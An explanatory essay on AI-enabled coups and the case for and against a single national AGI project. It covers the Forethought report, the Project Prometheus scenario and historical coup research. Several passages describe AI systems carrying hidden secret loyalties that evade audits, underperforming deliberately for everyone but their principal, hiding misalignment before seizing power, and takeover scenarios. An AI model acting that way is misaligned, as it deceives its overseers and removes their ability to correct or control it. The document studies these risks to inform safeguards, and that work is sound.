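# AI-enabled coups and national AGI projects

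## How a small group could use AI to seize power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group who use advanced AI for help that earlier plotters needed from people. As AI improves, governments face a choice about whether to take control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. State control could keep AGI's power accountable to the public, or it could give someone the means to take over.

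Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier projects, the organisations that build the most capable AI of their time. They don't say how many such people would want to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the eventual plotter starts with a much more modest aim than seizing power.

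### Why coups have needed people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers have also often refused to take part in coups.

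In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why soldiers' cooperation matters so much. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to end up on the winning side and acts on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest are unsure of one another and don't act. But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need the country's people to work for them. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction had spread so widely.

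AI could remove both needs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern the AI they use internally, also contrasts the many conspirators a traditional coup requires with the few an AI-enabled coup would require. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more generally that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. The paper is concerned with a slow loss of human influence that needs no plotter, but a plotter could deliberately exploit the same weakness. The resulting regime might also last, because it would depend less on human supporters, whose loyalty is hard to guarantee. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI.

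### The premise and its numbers

Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI that surpasses the top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They also assume this AI can do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers.

Their estimate of how much labour this would provide in 2030 starts from a 2024 projection by the research group Epoch AI. It gave the largest AI company computing power equal to about 100 million H100s, a leading AI chip of the time. At a realistic rate of use, that is roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI gets as much out of each operation as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent copies. Each copy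 can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the 1,800 or so that the average American works, so the total is equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion workers.

That is a very wide range. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, and one company's AI workforce would be a quarter of that number at the bottom of the range and 2,500 times that number at the top. Davidson and colleagues favour the top, partly because they think recent AI progress points to the lower figures for the brain and partly because they expect AI to find further efficiencies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the report's co-author Rose Hadshar, gives a lower figure of "millions" of superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. The calculation also assumes that all of the company's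 computing power is available for running copies. The systems could be run faster, but a fixed stock of chips would then support fewer of them.

Part of this premise has moved closer to reality since April 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes the passage to question whether the companies mean to slow down, but does not dispute the acceleration. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber-offence capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety framework. Both developments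 concern work on computers, and neither shows that robots could replace an infantry battalion.

### Loyalty and access

Given AI of this kind, Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. The most visible is **singular loyalty**, where an AI system openly obeys one leader over the law and institutions. Heads of state, commanders and company executives all stand to gain from it, and none would have to hide it. A president could say that military AI should of course obey the commander-in-chief. In the AXRP interview, Davidson argued that the US Constitution is plainly intended to limit a president's control of the military, but that its drafters did not have a robot army in mind. He was not confident that its wording, read line by line, would forbid one loyal to the president.

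A leader who wants AI in the army and the civil service to be personally loyal will face scrutiny, because many people will want those systems to obey the law first. Leaders have also sometimes limited their own power to set a precedent, as George Washington did in declining a third term. Still, a determined leader has real authority to push for loyalty, and it is hard to write the right rule for how much legal risk a system should take on, or for what it should do in a constitutional crisis when the courts and the president disagree about the law. The system may also not know enough about recent events to recognise an unlawful order. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues sketch, a military under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

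**Secret loyalty** is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Davidson and colleagues compare such a system to a human spy. An executive at a leading AI company has the most to gain from secret loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try to instill it. A head of state has less need for secrecy because he can demand obedience openly.

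As of 2025, the obstacle to building secretly loyal AI was the amount of technical work. It would have taken many people, and any of them might have noticed the plan. Automating AI research removes the need for those people. Once one generation of systems is secretly loyal to someone, that person can have it build the same loyalty into the next, until loyal systems reach the army. Detection might keep pace, since the tools for finding hidden aims will improve too. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside testers seldom detected secret loyalties, and that checks of the training data did better, though with uneven precision. Inspectors therefore need access to training data as much as they need skill, and a company could refuse that access on grounds of safety, national security or intellectual property.

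The remaining factor is **exclusive access**, where only a few people can use AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. This would be dangerous even if no army or ministry had adopted AI. Rival groups with similar AI could keep one another in check, so the danger depends on how few people control the most capable AI.

The number of frontier projects may fall because costs are rising steeply, governments may merge projects for security, and the first project to automate AI research could gain a large lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would deliver three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. Three years is about the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, so a rival four months behind would then be hopelessly behind. Up to 2025, however, the number of groups was growing. Epoch AI's data on the most expensive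 models list four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this trend, and that rivals can imitate models cheaply or steal them, but judge the pressures towards concentration to be stronger.

Control may also pass to fewer people within a project. A company can have sound safety reasons for keeping a dangerous capability from most of its staff, but the chief executive can insist on an exemption, and a head of state can claim one on national security grounds. Researchers now need access to the strongest models for their work, but they will lose that reason for access once AI does the work.

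### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues use a fictional scenario set in 2030 to show how the three factors combine. The US government launches Project Prometheus, which brings frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority, and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad powers to run it. Reeves develops a system that can improve itself, and gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, he asks his AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, what to do. It recommends making every future system secretly loyal to him. Security testing doesn't detect these loyalties because no outside organisation has AI as capable as the project's. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with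 a foreign power, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

The sequence matters because open obedience inside the project gives Reeves a workforce with no human witnesses. That workforce creates the hidden loyalty, and the project's technical advantage prevents anyone from finding it. Other sequences are possible. A president with a uniquely capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI into the army and whether the systems already there would go along with a coup. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately do worse work for everyone except its principal, which would give the principal exclusive access to its full capabilities.

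The story is weak evidence, and its last step requires an army that has already entrusted most of its force to AI. But state ownership does not stop Reeves, because the state appointed him, and no rival can inspect his work when the country has only one project. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary. They would then want it coup-proofed, meaning designed so that no small group inside could use it to seize power.

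### The paths to a coup

Four of the paths they describe involve military AI. In the simplest, the army deploys autonomous systems with a flawed command structure that puts one person's orders above the law, and that person eventually orders a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether they are legal. Once AI replaces those operators, preventing coups would require machines that sometimes refuse orders a commander insists are lawful, and armies may be reluctant to trust machines with that judgement.

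On the second path, the AI systems are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gave two reasons why weapons manufacturers have long supplied armies without overthrowing governments. Their weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the army and committed to the rule of law, and several competing firms would have to collude. Autonomous weapons remove the first safeguard, and the second is also lost if a single AI project's systems design all the weapons. Checks at the time of purchase may come too late, because the loyalty could have been introduced inside the project years earlier.

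The third path is hacking. Someone with far stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else might disable part of an automated army and take control of another part, especially if one project's AI had designed most of the army and left the same weaknesses throughout. Davidson and colleagues accept that existing forces are not autonomous or widespread enough for this to work.

The fourth path, a rapid and secret build-up of force, is the only one that does not depend on the army adopting AI first. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a lot of time, which makes it hard to hide. Automated research and factories might remove both requirements. A head of state could disguise the effort as procurement. A company could first dominate industry lawfully, then convert its factories to military production when the government moved to break it up. Davidson and colleagues think a company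 that set out directly to build an army in secret would face more risk and be less likely to succeed. This path also requires the most advanced technology, and Davidson told AXRP that it relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence.

None of the four requires control of the whole army. Small forces have carried out coups by keeping everyone else out of the fight. Davidson suggested that a loyal 10% of military AI could be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

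AI could also help with older methods of seizing power, such as backsliding, in which a leader gradually removes the checks on his power from within the political system. This ends in an executive coup, in which someone already in office gains unchecked power. Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of the whole process. Such leaders have had to keep a coalition together, with an ideology that supporters could believe in and officials willing to put it into practice. AI could replace many of those officials and let a government make full use of legal powers it now lacks the staff to exercise, for instance by bringing cases against its opponents. Job losses and international tension might add to the turmoil in which coups and backsliding tend to occur. A state funded by taxes from AI projects would also have less need to keep its citizens prosperous, as is the case in some oil states.

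Davidson thinks an executive coup could succeed through singular loyalty alone, because a leader whose robots already obey him doesn't need a brilliant adviser to find the strategy, which is obvious. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough, and expects that a leader who had it would use it mainly to get loyal systems into the army and the government. In August 2025, he also expected AI to become good at persuasion before long-range political strategy, because training offers far less feedback on strategy.

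### How hard is hard power to seize?

Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, gives reasons to doubt much of this in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. The US military has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft, tanks and missiles. People operate this equipment, guard it and generally keep it off the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including helicopters and drones, and argues that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with control of the whole internet and the power grid. The AI-enabled drones in service in 2026 mostly have human pilots, and crews still have to launch them. Armies also change slowly. Some US cavalry units were still on horseback in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler grants that any one of these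 obstacles could be overcome, but argues that a takeover would have to overcome all of them.

Steckler's argument is about rogue AI, a system that seizes power for itself, and it only partly applies to human plotters. It applies almost fully to hacking and to secretly building up force, because an outsider with excellent software would face the same crewed, guarded and disconnected equipment whether a human or an AI directed the attack. It also gives reason to think that an automated army is further off than Davidson and colleagues suggest, and soldiers can refuse orders as long as they remain at the controls.

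Steckler lists three preconditions for an AI takeover: the AI must want it, it must be able to defeat or deter armies, and people must be careless enough to give it the power. These constrain a head of state less. In a coup, the human plotter supplies the motive, and a president can deliberately order obedient systems for the army, so no carelessness is needed. He already commands the bases, so he doesn't need to capture them, and he doesn't need to defeat anyone if most units wait to see who wins, as they usually have in past coups. Democratic backsliding doesn't require robots. Slow procurement would still delay such a president, since a programme that takes decades will outlast any lawful term of office.

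So the objection weakens the case against company executives more than the case against presidents. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), first published in Forethought's newsletter, ranks the two similarly, for a different reason. Most of the risk it describes involves a head of government, mainly because a company must first get past its own government, which can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

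### The risk to the plotter

Some readers of the report raised a different difficulty. A plotter who hands an army to AI has to trust it. If the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, he may seize the country and then lose it to the AI. He would also struggle to check for misalignment, because he must often hide the plot from the people best able to examine the systems.

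Davidson and colleagues accept that this could happen. They write that a coup carried out with AI that hid its misalignment might "temporarily succeed", until the AI took power for itself. Constitutional government would fall either way. The risk of misalignment matters more as a deterrent, but whether it deters a plotter depends on what the plotter believes. No sensible plotter would give an army to an obviously misaligned system, but a president who wrongly thought the problem was solved would go ahead, and would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover", as Davidson told AXRP. Davidson conceded that if researchers did solve alignment, and everyone knew it, would-be plotters would lose a good reason to hold back.

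## Arguments for and against a single national project

If fear of misaligned AI does not deter a plotter, other people have to stop him. Who could do so depends on how many frontier projects a country has and on who commands them. These are separate questions, though proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI tend to treat them as one. A government could take over several companies without merging them, and a country could end up with a single private project because the other companies had fallen behind.

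| | Companies in command | State in command |
|---|---|---|
| **Several projects** | Rivals can test one another's systems and gain from exposing faults. The government has authority over all of them. | Separate agencies can compare systems, and the legislature, courts and voters can restrain them. One head of government may still command them all. |
| **One project** | The government can regulate or seize the company, but nobody else has AI good enough to inspect its systems. | The legislature, courts and voters can restrain the project's managers. No independent developer remains, and the head of government commands both the project and the army. |

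*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one way the US government might take control of frontier AI development without owning any AI companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If a government project used the Act to take all the computing power needed for frontier training, no one else could train a frontier model, even though every company remained privately owned. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

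Most of the debate compares several companies with one state project. These options differ in both the number of projects and who controls them, so evidence that companies are badly governed can look like a reason to merge them.

### What a merger removes

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry first about the loss of rivals under a single project. A competing developer has people skilled enough to recognise malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, those people would all work for the same employer. Competition also pushes each company to show that its AI serves its customers rather than its maker.

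Competition also spreads the technology, because companies that want customers sell better models sooner, to more people and for less money. A lone project could sell access too, but it would lose no market share by keeping its best systems to itself. Hadshar and Davidson think that withholding those systems would seriously weaken everyone outside the project, because the AI they have in mind is far more powerful than a chatbot.

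The remaining problem is that a single project would be closer to the government. The president has limited time, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each will work with the White House. A single project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

Davidson and colleagues apply this reasoning to coups in their 2025 report. If there were only one project, outsiders could not check its models for secret loyalties, as in the Project Prometheus scenario. They could not rely on the project's own audit either, because the AI doing the audit might have the same loyalty. If several projects had similar capabilities, an army could use one project's systems to monitor another's. A single project would also share its capabilities with fewer people, and it would be a single point of failure because the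 army and the ministries would all depend on it.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but call this a very uncertain guess. They are more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between the two.

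### Why put the state in command?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He mainly predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with privately owned companies. But he also thought such a project was the only sane option. He argued that if private companies built superintelligence, a chief executive might be able to "literally coup the US government", and wouldn't need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most employees.

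Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. The United States restrains its government's nuclear power through a chain of command, laws, courts and habits such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, rather than by letting companies keep their own arsenals. The army could already seize power, but these institutions have kept it from doing so for hundreds of years. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means OpenAI, where Sam Altman returned as chief executive soon after the board dismissed him.

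For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including people inside the leading companies, and found similar weaknesses. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was to "pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Dozens of researchers and officials complained that companies use their policy teams to filter what the government learns. The problem may get worse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes growing incentives for companies to keep their most capable systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. If voters and legislators don't know a system exists, they can't object to its use.

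Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case in which the first AGI project gains such an advantage that it becomes a de facto world government. A private company's AGI would by default answer to its chief executive or to the company's governing bodies. The executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the executive did none of these, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Democratic government has at least been tried as a way of controlling political power, whereas corporate governance was never designed to do so. The note treats this as one reason to prefer a government-led project, but doesn't claim that it settles the matter. It also prefers a project led by several democracies to one led by a single government.

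Other supporters of state control are less concerned with defence. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls the ownership of AI a "sovereignty question" that the public must win. Ackerman distrusts the handful of people who control the companies, and points out that almost nobody else can see what happens inside, so the public can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating its power to raise money. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensating their owners. This argument is about who should be in command, and a government could expropriate every AI company and still run them as competitors.

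Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer rejects both outright ownership and "soft" nationalisation, in which the state takes shares in companies or a part of their profits. Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas officials who own part of an industry end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Thierer also sees a danger to free speech. Instead of public ownership, Thierer would rely on broad taxes and general regulation. Much of the argument concerns innovation, but it also bears on coups, because officials who favour certain firms may reduce the number of independent developers. Partial public ownership need not have that effect, since the state could hold a minority share in every company without reducing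 the number of frontier projects.

### When the plotter gives the orders

A chain of command can restrain a scientist or manager who wants to seize power, but it protects much less against the person at the top. Aschenbrenner counts on generals to refuse illegal orders, yet his warning about chief executives assumes that AI will have replaced the employees who might have refused an executive's orders. A government project could automate the same jobs, and an army could replace the generals' subordinates with AI.

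Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example of how people can limit a leader's power by refusing orders. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. AI personally loyal to the president might have obeyed. According to the article, legislatures and companies would probably struggle to replace this check if it were lost. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to oversee military and intelligence uses of AI, many of which are secret. Companies are poorly placed to police what governments do with their models, partly because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

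Davidson and colleagues describe how a head of state might exploit a national project. In their scenario, he cites national security to bring all frontier AI under a new agency, and keeps for himself a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslide victories. He has opponents selectively prosecuted, carries out a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. His plan depends on AI that his opponents can't match, which the national project gives him.

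Secrecy would make such a plan harder to detect. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. Confirmation would help screen the project's director but would not restrain a sitting president. Harris and Harris, who want the United States to prepare for a national project, nonetheless warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Protecting the project from spies requires keeping the controlling group small, which leaves fewer people able to notice or resist a plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* concludes that many of its concerns about the internal use of AI would remain if companies merged into a government project.

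State command therefore guards best against coups by company executives. If most of the danger comes from heads of government, as *Paths to extreme power concentration* suggests, a national project reduces the smaller risk but increases the larger one. The increase would be smaller if a president could get the same AI from private companies anyway. But a company can refuse a contract, and a president who buys from several suppliers doesn't have exclusive use of their AI.

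### When one company pulls ahead

Having several companies may not help prevent a coup once one has a long lead, because the others could no longer inspect its systems or keep it in check. Davidson and colleagues accept that a serious risk of a coup remains even when several companies have similar capabilities.

Hadshar and Davidson propose rules to stop a leading company from becoming powerful enough to overpower everyone else. Outsiders would oversee how the company trains and uses its AI, and it would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a competitor who has them can run it. Effective compute measures computing power but also counts improvements in algorithms. Hadshar and Davidson think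 such rules could make the risk of total dominance very low if governments implemented them well.

Competition is a safeguard only if the state is strong enough to preserve it. The state is strong enough for now, because it can still stop a company that grows too powerful. *AGI and World Government* points out that the government's own project faces no such constraint. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding the equipment needed to make chips, but it would be dangerous to rely on these measures to enforce a constitution.

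Some supporters of a national project think this discussion is irrelevant because centralisation is inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson disagree. Rising costs may reduce the number of projects, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Antitrust law works against monopolies, and a government that wants to be closely involved can use defence contracts instead. A country might therefore settle on two or three projects. Even two projects could inspect each other, and each would have fewer competitors to race against than if there were six.

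### Theft, haste and AI takeover

The best argument for merging projects concerns dangers other than coups. Foreign spies or criminals might steal a model, and competition might lead companies to neglect safety until AI itself took power. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and, according to Aschenbrenner, could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. Without a merger, several companies would have to agree to slow down together.

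Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project's models would probably be harder to steal. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so adversaries might attack it sooner and harder. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. They think the government could instead provide security for every company, or require each to meet a high standard. Critics of their note replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more projects mean more people who might leak secrets. Hadshar and Davidson had already named security as a point on which they could be wrong, and they don't claim to be experts. The US government could test their view by trying to secure several companies before deciding that it must merge them.

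It is harder to judge whether a single project would make AI development more or less hasty. Merging American companies would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also combine their computing power, which could extend America's lead over China and leave more time for caution later. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by centralising its own AI development or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. Harris and Harris, who are on the other side of the debate, also expect that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide such a project, because of the energy it would use.

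Several projects also offer more than one chance to make AI safe. If two out of five companies learned to control their systems, they could show regulators that it was possible and help test the other three. A single project with a two-in-five chance of success would have a three-in-five chance of leaving nobody with a solution. This advantage disappears if AI becomes so dangerous that one careless company could cause a catastrophe.

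People's views of centralisation therefore depend heavily on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. They had not modelled the trade-off. Someone who put the risk of takeover at 40% and thought a single project would reduce it by a quarter would expect the risk to fall by ten percentage points, which could justify accepting a considerably higher risk of a coup. If they put the risk at 8%, the same proportional reduction would be only two points. And if centralisation intensified the race with China, as Hadshar and Davidson expect, it might not reduce the risk of takeover at all.

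Critics also argued that making the public wait a few years for the best AI matters little compared with the danger of totalitarian rule. The authors replied that they were worried about the imbalance of power during those years. Even a brief period in which a few people had far better AI than everyone else could let those few make their rule permanent.

### Designing a project that resists a coup

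If a government centralises AI development, Davidson and colleagues want it to centralise as little as possible. They prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the models the project trains. Hadshar and Davidson outline a narrow project that would carry out only the initial training and safety tests. Private companies would receive models nearly as good as its best, adapt them and sell them to the public. The government could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertisements or invest in the media.

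Davidson and colleagues would have legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project. Formal rules would require the project's AI to obey the law and would forbid using it for the political gain of a person or party. Senior officials would divide authority so that none could make too many decisions alone.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes some internal safeguards. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what existing systems may do. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves. Employees could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to record and resolve each complaint. A separate team would plan for crises, including an attempted power grab from within.

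Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a system for urgent warnings modeled on the one US intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, the original system cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposed system would send warnings about dangerous AI capabilities to the board, the project's auditors and risk team, and chosen officials in the executive branch. That would help stop a rogue scientist, but if the plotter were the president, it would be more important for the warning to reach Congress.

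Harris and Harris take the control of nuclear weapons as a model, since major decisions there can require several people's approval, but they see a difficulty in copying it. Someone operating a nuclear weapon has few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to fire, so a second person can easily understand what they are approving. An instruction to an AI system can ask for almost anything, so the project would need some way to check its content. If the AI were persuasive enough, Harris and Harris would not let any staff member consult it alone. They also want overseers to speak directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems.

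*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* expects that a government would design a national AGI project in response to a crisis and use whatever plan already existed. It therefore recommends preparing a plan now, with compulsory outside audits, oversight that can work with classified information, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that any of these designs would be enough. They argue that selling access and submitting to audits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. They also ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was immensely powerful. In a later report, Davidson and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service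 on its own, and other powerful people may fight to keep their share of control. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists who would attempt a coup only if the means were already within reach.

A good reason to prefer partnership to nationalisation is that an independent supplier can refuse the government's terms. Competition also depends on policy, since a president might end it by taking control of the chips. But he would have to do that publicly, against rich companies with lawyers, whereas he could secretly tell a classified project to ignore its auditors. The safeguards most likely to survive a hostile president are those he can't cancel by order, such as a rival developer's own computing power or an allied government's copy of the model.

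## Past coups and estimates of the risk from AI

The value of such safeguards depends on how likely a seizure of power is and who would attempt it. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence consists of the record of past coups and estimates by a few researchers.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled a dataset for those years because no existing one covered the whole world for the entire period. Seven coups took place between January 2008 and December 2010, although scholars had lost interest in coups by then.

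Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt if it is "illegal and overt", comes from the military or other elites within the state, and aims to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. In April 2002, for example, plotters removed President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela for about two days, so by this test their coup failed.

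Coup totals depend on which events a dataset counts. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a separate dataset that also includes conspiracies nobody carried out. One update added 94 events, 66 of which came from cases that Powell and Thyne had examined and discarded.

Successful coups have been rare in established democracies. In recent decades, democracies have more often failed through backsliding, which Davidson and colleagues discuss alongside conventional coups. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes backsliding. It covers the attempt to overthrow Chávez but not the gradual removal of checks on Venezuela's presidents, which did far more to end democracy there.

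### Why a few battalions can be enough

In *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on in his remarks about soldiers and radio stations, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. This differs from the more intuitive views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger force wins, or as a kind of election within the army, which the more popular side wins.

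Suppose an army has ten battalions and one rebels. The other nine commanders mainly want to end up on the winning side, so they back whichever side they expect the others to back. Depending on those expectations, the coup could collapse within hours or the single battalion could take the country, even if the weapons and the commanders' opinions of the government are the same in both cases. A radio broadcast changes expectations more effectively than nine private telephone calls, because each commander knows that the others have heard it too.

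The same mechanism can defeat a coup. In February 1981, members of Spain's Civil Guard took the parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Most other commanders waited. King Juan Carlos then appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution, and the coup was over the next day.

*Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions*, a LessWrong post from a member of the organisation EuroSafeAI, argues that democracies prevent coups largely through legitimacy of this kind, which gives everyone the same side to rally to. Democracies also spread the power to block decisions across many offices and rely on professional norms. Autocrats depend more on counterbalancing, or setting up rival armed forces to watch each other. The post cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who observed that no democracy with an income per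 person above Argentina's in 1975, roughly $14,000 in today's money, has ever fallen, by coup or otherwise. The author thinks Turkey now makes this doubtful but that the general trend holds.

Even a perfect record would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 25 rich democracies each had a 0.2% risk of a successful coup every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 60 years, or 1,500 country-years. Yet that annual risk adds up to almost 6% per country over 30 years. The calculation also assumes that the conditions protecting democracies stay the same, which people worried about AI doubt.

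### Coups that need no soldiers

Of the plotters whom Davidson and colleagues consider most likely, only military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition. A head of state who makes himself unaccountable is already the sitting executive, so he doesn't unseat one. A company's chief executive is not part of the state apparatus. A plot that relies on secret loyalties might not become overt until it was nearly complete. The frequency of past coups is therefore weak evidence of how often these people would try or succeed. A seven-day test of success is also of little use for judging a regime that might last indefinitely because it no longer needs human supporters.

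The record of past coups is more useful for showing which obstacles AI would remove. Legitimacy, veto points and professional norms work by influencing the many people whose cooperation a plotter needs. A king's broadcast opposing a coup would not sway a robot battalion whose makers had fixed its loyalties in training. For a long time, though, armies would probably contain both people and machines, and Singh's account would still apply to the people. An automated unit that was certain to obey could act as the first rebel battalion, and if the human units expected it to win, it would not have to defeat them.

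Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that rulers can easily use AI to escape their dependence on people. The essay summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. AI seems to offer a way out because it can monitor or replace subordinates, but they may resist. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

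A ruler who replaces the bureaucrats altogether depends instead on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and can't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard that eventually sold the throne to the highest bidder. If they sided with a challenger, they could delay warnings or switch off a recognition system at the right moment without anyone in the palace noticing. Russia already gives such workers special treatment. When technology workers began leaving in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and it later exempted them from mobilisation.

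The engineers would be a much weaker check than an army. A plotter could bribe or watch twenty people far more easily than twenty thousand, and the engineers could stage a coup of their own. They would also stop being a check if AI learned to maintain itself. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future, but reports meeting a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will automate AI research, so in their scenarios the engineers lose their leverage, as the soldiers do.

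### Two forecasts

Davidson has put the risk of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years. Coups in general are far more common, with seven worldwide in the three years to the end of 2010. No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so any estimate has to combine guesses about how quickly AI will improve, whether safeguards will hold and whether anyone will try. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but the risk would more likely be concentrated in the years when armies and governments were handing their work over to AI.

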